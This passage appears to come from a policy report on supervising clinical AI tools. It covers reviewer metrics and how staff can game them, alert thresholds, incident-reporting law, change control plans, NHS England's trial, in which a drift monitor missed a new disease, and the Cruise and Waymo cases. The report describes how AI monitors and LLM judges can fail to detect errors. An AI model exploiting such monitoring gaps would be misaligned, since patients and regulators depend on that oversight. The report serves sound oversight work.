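| Signal | What it measures | How reviewers can game it | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether there was time to read the output | Leave the window open | Almost none, since software records it |
| Depth of edits | How much the reviewer changed | Reword harmless sentences | Little for a word count, more if someone classifies the edits |
| Override rate | How often the reviewer rejects the output | Reject a few borderline outputs | One click, or longer if they must give a reason |
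| Planted errors | The share of known errors caught | Warn colleagues, or learn what planted errors look like | Time to write realistic errors and review extra cases |

Review time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too fast to be complete. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word note takes over two minutes to read, so a doctor who signs it after 15 seconds hasn't read it all. A longer time is little evidence of a careful review. In Chen's study, which used eye-tracking cameras, readers' gaze rested on each point for an average of 0.54 seconds when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.56 seconds without AI. The readers missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them too, but a timer in the application would hardly register the difference in gaze time.

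How much doctors edit AI-drafted notes varies widely for harmless reasons. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Correcting a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams changes one word, while reorganising a paragraph changes dozens, so the type of edit matters more than the amount. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 200 encounters and found that doctors edited clinical facts, such as orders and symptoms, much more often than style. A fall in factual corrections would be a better reason to audit a doctor's notes than a fall in changed words, though better drafts could also reduce factual corrections.

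Similar override rates can result from different habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked how often radiologists hovered over the AI's alerts with the cursor. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 percent of the AI's positive findings. Those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both agreed with 81 percent. The researchers think that those who rarely hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered most often were examining its findings closely.

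Planting errors is the most direct test because the supervisor knows the right answer. The hospital inserts a faulty draft among routine cases and records whether the doctor corrects it. The software must withdraw the draft before it can reach a patient's record, even if the doctor signs it. The errors should include omissions, since *For the record* notes that reviewers find these especially hard to spot.

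If a hospital plants one error in every 50 notes and a doctor reviews 20 notes a day, the doctor will take ten weeks to see 20 planted errors. A doctor who catches 16 of them has a measured catch rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Planting more errors would speed up the test but might make doctors more alert than usual. Pooling the results of a whole department is therefore better than ranking individuals, and would also give staff less reason to cheat.

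A hospital could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's output, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests for breast imaging. The record would show when the AI changed a reviewer's mind and, once the right answer was known, whether the change was an improvement. Reviewing cases this way takes about as long as working without the AI, so it is probably practical only for a random sample.

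### Compared with what?

Defenders of AI tools argue that a reviewer who misses some of a tool's errors may still do better than a doctor working alone. Unaided doctors also forget allergies and misread scans, so a hospital that rejected every tool whose errors sometimes get past review could leave patients worse off.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors graded the notes without knowing which were which. The edited drafts scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for the notes written without AI, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

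The researchers also found omissions in six drafts. Of the 36 handwritten notes for those cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft. One draft contained invented treatment, including a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

The comparison has weaknesses. The doctors always wrote by hand first and began editing the AI drafts an hour later, so they already knew the cases. The researchers looked for omissions in the AI drafts and checked whether the doctors had made the same ones, so they didn't count anything that only the doctors left out. When they counted only the first time the graders saw each case, the edited drafts no longer scored significantly higher for correctness.

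The unedited drafts scored 4.45 for correctness, slightly higher than the edited ones, even though reviewers had removed the invented splint from five of the six notes. Average scores are a poor guide to rare, serious errors, and a hospital that relied on them alone might wrongly conclude that review was a waste of time.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5 percent of the AI's responses. They usually caught it, and working with the AI led to fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists reported the invented content themselves, so the 6.5 percent excludes anything they failed to notice.

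A fair comparison in a hospital needs three sets of outputs from similar cases: work done without AI, unedited AI drafts, and AI drafts that a person has reviewed. Comparing the reviewed drafts with the work done without AI shows whether the tool helps, and comparing them with the unedited drafts shows what the reviewer adds. Graders who don't know how each output was produced should check all three sets against the same recording or outcome, and count omissions, invented details and serious errors separately. Running the tool in shadow mode before launch would supply both the work done without AI and the unedited drafts.

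The hospital needs about 1,060 notes in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 8 to 5 percent of notes. At five minutes a note, grading just two of the sets takes about 175 hours.

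## Setting alarm thresholds, responding and approving updates

Every alert from a monitor creates work for someone. The alert threshold determines the total amount of work and how many harmful outputs go unseen.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a tool to draft 50,000 notes a week, and 50 of them would harm a patient if nobody corrected them. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful notes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It raises 45 true alerts and 999 false ones, and misses five harmful notes. Only about one alert in 23 is real, because harmless notes outnumber harmful ones by about 1,000 to one.

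The hospitals can move the threshold, or run a second check on the flagged notes before a person sees them. The table assumes that a person needs five minutes for each alert:

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review a week | Harmful notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (catches 98%, wrongly flags 10%) | 49 | 4,995 | 420 | 1 |
| Original threshold (90%, 2%) | 45 | 999 | 87 | 5 |
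| Higher threshold (70%, 0.2%) | 35 | 100 | 11 | 15 |
| Original threshold plus a second check | 40 | 100 | 12 | 10 |

In this example, the second check takes about as much staff time as the higher threshold but misses five fewer harmful notes. It can do this only if it uses information the first check lacked, such as the patient's existing allergy list. If both checks are language models reading the same transcript, the second may well misjudge the same notes. If the second check cleared only half of the false alerts, reviewers would still face about 500 a week.

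### Setting a threshold from the harm it should prevent

If reviewing a note costs *c* and a harmful note that gets through costs *H* on average, a note is worth reviewing when its probability of being harmful exceeds *c*/*H*. If a review costs €8 and a missed harmful note costs €2,000, the threshold is 0.4 percent. The average note, with a 0.1 percent probability of being harmful, falls below it, while the average flagged note, at 4.3 percent, is far above it. This threshold assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful note. If they catch only 60 percent, it rises to about 0.7 percent.

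Few hospitals would want to put an exact price on an injury, but they can compare the costs of neighbouring thresholds. Moving from the higher threshold to the original one adds 909 alerts and catches ten more harmful notes, at about €730 per extra note. Moving from the original threshold to the lower one adds 4,000 alerts and catches four more, at €8,000 per extra note. A hospital that would pay €2,000 to prevent the average harm should choose the original threshold, though it should probably choose the lower one for errors that can kill.

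The hospital also needs an alarm for the system as a whole, based on the error rate. In the earlier example, a hospital drafts 1,000 notes a week and clinicians check a random 100. If the usual error rate of 4 percent doubled, there would be 40 extra faulty notes a week. If the hospital will accept an average of no more than 80 extra faulty notes before the alarm, it needs an alert within two weeks on average. The threshold of eight errors meets that limit, while a threshold of nine would take almost two and a half weeks.

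If a false alarm every 21 weeks is too often, the hospital could check 200 notes a week and set the threshold at 16, which keeps the delay just under two weeks and reduces false alarms to about one every 143 weeks. If it wants to check after every note, it could instead use the sequential tests described earlier.

### Detectable changes that don't matter

Large samples can make trivial changes in outputs statistically significant, just as they can with inputs. Suppose software scores all 50,000 notes for clumsy wording, and the share with a problem rises from 4 to 4.3 percent in a week. Chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 2 percent of the time, but the change harms no patients. In the same week, the number of notes with a wrong dose might double from five to ten, which the hospital should investigate at once. Chance would produce a difference at least that large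 about 30 percent of the time, so a significance test would not flag it.

It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds by severity. NHS England's chapter in the MHRA's case study report cites the CREOLA paper on AI-written notes, in which 44 percent of invented statements were major errors, compared with 16.7 percent of omissions. The errors also clustered in the assessment and plan sections of the notes. NHS England recommends counting critical errors per document. A rate per word can fall simply because the tool writes longer notes, even if the number of dangerous mistakes stays the same.

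### Who does what when an alarm sounds

For the note-writer, the hospital and the provider could agree on a ladder that gives each step an owner and a deadline:

| Step | When to take it | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The weekly sample reaches the threshold | Hospital's clinical safety officer | Start the same day, report within three working days |
| Add human review | The cause is still unknown, or the errors could injure someone | Head of the affected department | Within 24 hours |
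| Restrict use | The errors are concentrated in one clinic, patient group or type of note | Clinical safety officer | The same day |
| Roll back | The errors began with an update | Provider's release manager | Within four hours of the request |
| Stop | A patient has been injured, or no safe version is available | Hospital's duty manager, at any hour | Within 15 minutes |
| Notify | The law or the trial's terms require a report | Provider's head of regulatory affairs | Hospital tells the provider the same day; provider meets the legal deadline |

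The owners don't have to take the steps in order. A wrong dose that reaches a patient justifies stopping the system immediately, and the deadline for notifying the authorities keeps running during the other steps. In a sandbox, the supervising authority can also suspend the trial. Each owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

NHS England's team decided that how widely to restrict use should depend on whether the required change affects the whole system or only some users, not on how many hospitals have a problem. For example, a local restriction is enough if one hospital's new record template causes blank allergy fields, but every hospital should act if the underlying model causes them, even if only one has noticed.

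Rolling back an update also leaves its errors in patients' records. If a faulty update drafted 2,000 notes and 8 percent contain serious errors, about 160 notes need correcting. The hospital can find the notes that the update drafted if its log includes version numbers, but clinicians still have to read them to find the errors.

Sometimes there is no safe earlier version to return to. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on monitoring and updates pointed out that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic, because staffing and workflows change once people rely on a tool. They also found it unclear in practice whether the manufacturer or the hospital is responsible for keeping the service running. The hospital could test its plan for working without the tool by switching it off for a day every few months.

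### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives the latest dates, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

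| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the exact location is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, some providers report to the AI Office instead, mainly the largest online platforms and search engines, and companies whose system runs on their own general-purpose model.

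A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and add details later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. This could conflict with a quick rollback. The provider should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, tell the authority, and then roll back. These steps need not take more than an hour. The authority can order its own measures, including a recall, within seven days of the report.

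For medical devices, Article 73 requires a report only when the incident breaches fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and injuries. For example, a manufacturer would report an injury caused by a diagnostic tool under device law, but would report the tool's unlawful discrimination against a group of patients under Article 73.

It is unclear when providers must start reporting incidents under Article 73. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from a privacy-law think tank, notes that the amendments kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, and they set no separate date for Article 73. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start only on the postponed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the obligations that lawmakers were delaying. So in practice, providers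 will probably have to report from the later dates.

The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That leaves providers of the listed high-risk systems three months to use it. Companies that wait for the template before choosing thresholds will have little time to collect a baseline.

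In Great Britain, manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products under Part 4A of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which was added by a 2024 amendment. They must report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health. Patients and clinicians can also report problems through the agency's Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA acknowledges in its programme report that these rules assume a discrete, detectable change in performance, while some AI systems change continuously. A slow rise in omitted allergies might never produce an incident that anyone recognises as serious.

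### Agreeing on updates in advance

Fixing a fault usually means changing the product, and a significant change to a regulated device can require reassessment. A predetermined change control plan avoids a new assessment for updates the approving body has already accepted. The plan describes each type of update, its limits, the tests it must pass and how to reverse it.

In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve such a plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for testing and releasing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, when a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined at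 the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The UK's version is in draft regulations that the MHRA (2026) published for comment on 8 May 2026. Before making any change under the plan, a manufacturer would need approval from an approved body, one of the organisations that certify higher-risk devices. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, changes within the plan would then avoid full recertification. The draft excludes Class I devices because manufacturers certify those themselves.

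Participants in the MHRA's workshop agreed that a plan shouldn't cover changes to a device's intended purpose or changes that would raise its risk class. They also thought a company shouldn't use a plan for changes it can't monitor adequately. NHS England's trial showed that this second condition is hard to meet for language models.

### NHS England's trial of a plan

Safe Summarisation is a tool that NHS England built to summarise the notes from a patient's hospital stay. It copies relevant quotations from the notes, uses them to write a summary in four sections, and lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician accepts each section, edits it or asks for a rewrite. In the second phase of the AI Airlock, NHS England tested whether a change control plan could govern updates to the tool. The plan had four categories of change:

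- changes to the prompts
- changes to the reference material that the model can consult
- replacement of the underlying model
- changes to the monitoring, including the amount of human oversight

Each category had its own triggers, evidence requirements, red-amber-green status and human sign-off. Starting an update flagged the relevant measures for review, and the platform blocked the update until it met the thresholds. Routine monitoring used the same measures, so a fall in live performance and a failed update would show up in the same figures.

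An LLM judge scored each summary on groundedness (the share of sentences that the source notes supported), completeness (the share of required points that the summary covered), conciseness, readability and toxicity. For each test, the team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the scores before and after the change had different distributions.

A separate check used 49 questions written with clinicians, such as what allergies the patient has. A language model answered each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Scores above 0.7 counted as strong agreement, and scores from 0.40 to 0.7 as a partial match. Lower scores suggested lost or invented information and were sent to a human. If the notes contained an answer but the summary didn't, the score was zero. This check can find omissions,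 which many monitors miss, but it may overlook a dangerous difference between similarly worded answers, such as "likely" instead of "confirmed".

The team designed four scenarios, all with synthetic notes:

| Scenario | What the team expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Better groundedness and completeness, nothing significantly worse | Better completeness and conciseness, worse readability |
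| Tell the model to write as a senior consultant, or as an administrative assistant | More complete and concise as a consultant, more readable as an assistant | As expected, except that the gain in conciseness wasn't significant |
| Introduce a new disease halfway through a four-week period | A visible change in the scores, then recovery after a fix | No change until the team removed other details from the notes |
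| Detect clinicians who rely too much on the tool | Much shorter reviews or fewer edits | Not completed |

### Did the new model pass?

Before replacing the model, the team compared the two versions on factors such as training, reasoning and use of long documents. It rated most of the differences as low risk, partly because both models come from Anthropic. However, the newer model refuses fewer requests, which needed monitoring. It might include material on overdoses or self-harm that the old model had left out, which clinicians would have to review.

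Taken literally, the plan's criteria would have blocked the new model, because readability was significantly worse and groundedness didn't improve significantly. The groundedness criterion may have been impossible to meet. When the team ran one set of notes through the system 500 times, groundedness stayed at its maximum of 1.0.

The fall in readability may not matter much either. The new model put more information into each summary, and the judge scored readability for a non-clinician, although the tool's main users include clinicians. The judge was also the old model, Claude 3.7, so it was scoring its own summaries as well as its replacement's.

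NHS England concluded that software can detect the effects of a new model but that people must decide what those effects mean. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for pass marks, because a pass mark gives patients little protection if a company can explain away a failure after seeing the result. It would be better to decide in advance which failures block an update, such as invented doses or missing allergies, and which only prompt a review, such as poor readability.

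The completeness results need caution too. The scores varied widely when the team reran the same notes, and nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians. The team decided its measure of completeness was probably inadequate and used the 49 questions instead. Yet completeness was the main improvement in both the model test and the consultant test.

### Why the monitor missed a new disease

In its summary of the trial, NHS England says language models "actively resist standard drift detection". This doesn't mean that the models try to evade monitoring. When the invented disease X appeared in the notes, the model used the surrounding symptoms and treatment to summarise it, so the scores stayed steady. An older kind of AI, trained to recognise a fixed set of diseases, would be more likely to fail visibly.

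The team also suspected that the judge had the same blind spot as the tool. Neither model had learned about disease X in training, so the judge could have missed mistakes in how the tool described it. If it did, the monitor had failed, but if the summaries were still accurate, there was no harm to detect. Clinicians would have had to grade the summaries to find out which was true.

To produce a visible change, the team deleted the symptoms and other details from the new patients' notes, leaving only direct references to the disease. Average completeness then fell. The team acknowledged that this was a forced example, because the model had less information. They planned to fix the drop by giving the model reference material about the disease. According to the chapter's conclusions, completeness returned to baseline after this fix, but the detailed findings describe the fix only as a potential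 change.

The team recommends watching the inputs for anything unexpected and giving users a quick way to report problems. Counting unfamiliar terms in the incoming notes would probably have revealed disease X on the first day, without anyone having to judge the summaries.

The trial is evidence that a team can write such a plan and run updates through it, but much weaker evidence that the plan would protect patients. The trial used no real patients' notes and no clinicians working under time pressure, and the team didn't test for bias or count serious errors more heavily than minor ones. NHS England itself calls the framework "plausible and internally consistent, rather than proven in live conditions". The tool would fall outside the UK's draft rules because NHS England intends to certify it as a Class I device.

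### When small updates add up

Suppose a plan lets each update reduce the share of allergies that the note-writer records by up to one percentage point. If the note-writer starts at 98 percent, ten updates could all stay within the limit and together bring it down to 88 percent. If 300 patients a week have an allergy, missing allergies would rise from 6 to 36 a week.

The remedy is to compare every update with the version the regulator originally approved, as well as with the previous one, and to limit the total decline to perhaps two points. A large cumulative decline is also easier to detect than a small drop between versions. On 500 test cases, a score of 98 percent has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, which can easily hide a one-point fall but not a ten-point one. The company should keep the original test cases for these comparisons and add new ones as the product's use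 expands, because a fixed set gradually becomes less representative.

Accumulated updates can also change whether a product counts as a medical device, and in which class. Numan, another company in the Airlock, planned to expand Nu, its chatbot for people on a weight-loss programme, in four stages. The chatbot would first encourage healthy habits, then use data on weight and sleep, then explain blood tests that a clinician had reviewed, and finally remember a patient's history and personalise its advice by itself. Numan expected the first two versions not to count as medical devices, the third to be Class I and the fourth to be Class IIa, which requires assessment by an approved body. Accuracy tests would not reveal this change, so someone has to review the whole product periodically against its stated purpose.

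Companies could object that a limit on accumulated change would slow down safety fixes. To reduce delays, the limit can apply to how far the product's behaviour has moved rather than to the number of updates, and an urgent fix could go ahead immediately, with the full review afterwards.

EU law may give companies a reason to keep each update small. High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, points out that the law doesn't define how large such a change must be. A company could therefore present a redesign as a series of minor updates. Regulators could make this harder by judging the total change since the rules took effect.

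### When the supplier changes the model

Many AI products run on a model that another company can update or withdraw. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually fall outside a change control plan. But NHS England concluded that some switches may be manageable with clear thresholds and controls. Its evidence was a single switch between two models from the same company, tested on synthetic notes, so treating a switch as outside the plan seems the better default for now.

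But requiring a full reassessment doesn't help if the supplier retires the old model before the assessment is finished, so the provider needs enough notice to test the replacement. As in the earlier comparison of drafts, clinicians would have to grade about 1,060 notes from each version to have a good chance of telling a 5 percent error rate from an 8 percent one. At 100 notes a week, grading the new version's notes alone would take almost 11 weeks, so 30 days' notice would be far too short.

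The contract should therefore fix the model's version, guarantee several months' notice, and require the supplier to keep both versions available while the provider runs the new one in shadow mode. The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems some leverage here. Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, and suppliers of general-purpose models can't avoid the duty by releasing their models under a free and open-source licence.

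The provider can check for unannounced updates by running the same 50 stored cases every night and comparing any change in the results with the normal variation between runs. A sudden shift would be a reason to call the supplier and start the hospital's response ladder, even if no clinician had complained.

If the old model becomes unavailable before the tests are complete, the hospital should treat the new version as an untested product. It can stop using the tool, or have a clinician check every draft against the recording until there is enough evidence to relax the checks again.

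## What the supervision has found, missed and cost

Whether a supervision scheme is worth keeping depends mostly on how much harm it found or prevented, how quickly it did so, which rules changed as a result, and how much money and time it took from regulators, firms and hospitals. Each of these needs a comparison with what would have happened without the scheme, and almost no published evaluation makes that comparison for safety.

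### Compared with no supervision

Counting reported harms can give the wrong answer, because people who look harder find more. Suppose two groups of hospitals use the same note-writing tool, but only one group has a monitor:

| Notes per month | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful notes drafted | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful notes that staff find | 80 | 10 |
| Harmful notes that staff correct in time | 60 | 5 |
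| Harmful notes that remain | 40 | 95 |

The monitored hospitals report eight times as many harmful notes as the unmonitored ones, although fewer than half as many remain in their records. A fair evaluation needs a count that doesn't depend on the monitor. For example, clinicians could read the same number of randomly chosen notes from each group a month later and check which errors remain.

Detection delay also has to be compared with how long the problem would have taken to surface without the monitor. If a monitor raises an alert two weeks after a harmful update, and doctors would have complained after three, it sped up detection by one week. Similarly, new guidance is a benefit of the supervision only if the regulator would not have issued it anyway. The cost of testing should be included only if the firm would otherwise have skipped the tests.

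The hospitals could get a good comparison by introducing the monitor in random order, because those still waiting would show what happens without it. The best-known study of a regulatory sandbox makes a similar comparison, but the firms did not enter the sandbox in random order.

### Does a sandbox help firms to raise money?

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined the FCA's original sandbox for financial firms. The FCA admitted firms in rounds, so the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 applicants in the first five rounds, and 56 of those accepted had good enough data for the main analysis.

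After entering the FCA's sandbox, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than those still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1 percent. The effect was strongest in the first year and larger for small and young firms. It was also larger for money from foreign or first-time investors, which suggests that the FCA's involvement reassured investors who knew little about the firm.

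The 15 percent figure is a rough estimate. Firms raised no capital in about 94 percent of quarters, and a percentage estimated from data with so many zeros can depend heavily on the method. The researchers say, however, that other methods gave similar results.

By early 2022, 75 percent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 percent of similar firms that never entered. Some of that gap may arise because the FCA selects firms for genuine innovation. It doesn't publish the names of the firms it rejects, so outsiders can't compare the accepted firms with those it narrowly rejected.

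Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same sandbox by pairing each start-up in it with a similar company outside, which gave them 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but no better after the sandbox than before it. The FCA may therefore have picked strong firms without making them stronger. However, with so few pairs, the study could well have missed an effect as large as the one Cornelli and colleagues found.

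Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and other start-ups in that industry raised more money. The newcomers may have learned from what the FCA had accepted, or the FCA may have favoured industries that were already about to grow.

A firm that sells unsuitable loans can still raise money, survive for years and file patents, so these measures don't show whether customers were safe. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effects on consumers, and neither study counted customers' losses or complaints. Researchers could use the same staggered entry to compare upheld complaints per 1,000 customers if the FCA released the figures for each firm. They would need to pool many rounds because small firms have few customers.

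### What the AI Airlock produced

The MHRA has commissioned an independent evaluation of each completed phase of its AI Airlock. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae observed meetings, read programme documents and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. The agency took on five of the pilot's 40 applicants, and four finished.

The firms told the Nottingham team that writing test plans took longer than some of them had expected. They said they would have had to do most of this work eventually, but the Airlock made them do it sooner. Neither evaluation gives a closer account of what would have happened without the scheme. If the firms are right, much of the benefit to them was speed, and they would have spent much of the money later anyway.

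The second phase had 51 applications for seven places. The research agency Woodnewton studied it through interviews, observation and surveys. Participants were very satisfied with the programme and trusted it as a place for open discussion, but some found the workshops too theoretical or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Six months was too short for the work, and the Airlock's technical experts suggested six to twelve months. According to the MHRA's report on the phase, the most consistent request was for clearer guidance for the whole sector. One participant said the real value would come when the lessons turned into guidance and regulation.

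Both evaluations relied mainly on people who took part in or ran the programme. Those people are good judges of whether a workshop was useful, but they can't know whether patients are safer. The Airlock's tests were also designed not to affect anyone's care, so they could reveal faults in products but not prevent injuries directly.

They did reveal some faults, including the invented content in TORTUS's notes and the new disease that NHS England's monitor missed. The pilot also produced a comparison from AutoMedica, whose SmartGuideline product answers medical questions using official clinical guidelines. On 436 questions, a baseline language model invented information 23 times and SmartGuideline never did. Because both answered the same questions, this is good evidence that drawing on the guidelines helped, although by the 3/*n* rule SmartGuideline's true rate of invention could still be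 as high as 0.7 percent.

Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports for testing a tool that summarises scan findings, and another model to judge the results. The team ran out of time to check whether the summaries were clinically accurate. According to the MHRA's pilot report, the model being used had also been trained on the hospital records behind the test reports, so it may have done better on them than it would on new records.

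In the pilot, the MHRA's team didn't review the firms' technical files or see the datasets used for testing. In the second phase, the firms again carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results. The agency considers this appropriate because the Airlock explores problems with regulation and doesn't approve products. But a firm could have picked easy test cases without the agency noticing, so the error rates are weaker evidence than if the MHRA had chosen the cases itself.

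It is also hard to say which rules changed because of the Airlock. The second-phase report makes 31 recommendations to the MHRA, manufacturers and others. One is that the MHRA should develop legal provisions for predetermined change control plans, but the agency had published draft regulations on them a month before the report came out. Officials may have used the Airlock's unpublished findings, or they may have written the same draft without them. The agency could make this easier to judge by listing the Airlock test that prompted each change to a rule or guidance document.

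### Early results from finance and Spain

The FCA has not yet evaluated AI Live Testing, its newer scheme for firms about to release AI to customers. In 2025 it planned to take two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists seven firms in the first cohort, and FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) lists eight in the second. Scottish Widows is in both. The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA will publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

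So far, the FCA has published a collection of good and poor practice, which came out in October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on ordinary supervision and discussions with the industry as well as live testing. *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports one of the FCA's concerns, that firms may depend too much on the companies that supply their AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules, so it clarifies the rules without changing them.

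Examples like these can help a bank avoid another bank's mistake. A supervisor would also want to know how common the mistake is, and whether live testing revealed it sooner than ordinary supervision would have. The 2027 evaluation could answer this by reporting how many faults the tests found that firms had missed, how long each had existed, and how many launches firms changed or cancelled. Satisfaction scores and the number of applicants would be much less informative.

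Spain has gone further in turning a sandbox into public guidance. It selected 12 high-risk AI systems for a pilot in 2025, and that December its AI supervisory agency drew on the pilot to publish 16 guides to complying with the AI Act. Any firm can use them, which is what participants in the Airlock were asking for. But the guides do not report how the 12 systems performed, so they are little help in judging whether the pilot caught anything dangerous.

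### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Driverless taxis are a harder test of supervision because they operate on public roads at a scale no hospital trial has reached. California's scheme shares many features with a sandbox, though the state doesn't call it one. Companies move through a series of permits, report crashes to regulators, and can lose a permit if their cars prove unsafe. In August 2023, the state allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours.

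On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video 11 days after the crash and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to stop them from pulling over after this kind of collision.

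Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees didn't point out the dragging, although more than 100 people at Cruise already knew about it. The firm didn't find that they had intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things.

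Federal authorities judged the written reports more harshly. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a month later, and Cruise no longer operates a taxi service.

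The Cruise car's recording was complete, so a better monitor would not have helped. The regulator lacked the recording because it relied on Cruise to present and explain it. If the terms had required Cruise to hand over the original video and sensor data within, say, 24 hours of any injury, a faulty connection or an incomplete summary would have been much less likely to keep the facts from the regulator. A hospital trial could likewise give the regulator the full log of any case in which a patient is injured, before the company writes its account.

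### Waymo and the school buses

Two years later, people outside the company brought a different fault to regulators' attention. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless taxi from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report.

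In Austin, Texas, school buses already carried cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Between the start of the school year in August and 20 November 2025, the school district recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. In one case, the car passed while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. At least five of the passes happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district kept recording violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

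None of the 19 passes was a crash, so the federal rule that requires companies to report crashes would not have revealed them. Waymo's cars carry cameras too, but an automatic monitor can flag only the violations it recognises. If it relies on the same software that misjudged the bus, it will probably misjudge the same cases. The district's cameras didn't depend on that software, and after the update they showed that the fix had not worked.

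The district's count covers only one city and only the buses with working cameras. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped bus. The bus problem is evidence that a system with a good average record can repeat one dangerous mistake for months. It isn't evidence that the cars are more dangerous overall, since Waymo's published crash rates are well below those of human drivers.

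Hospitals have sources that could serve the same purpose as the bus cameras. Besides pharmacy records, they have blood tests that show when a patient's kidneys are failing, and patients can say whether a note describes them correctly. But the MHRA acknowledges that people don't use its Yellow Card reporting scheme enough, so a trial's terms should specify who will compare these sources with the company's log, and how often.

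### What supervision costs

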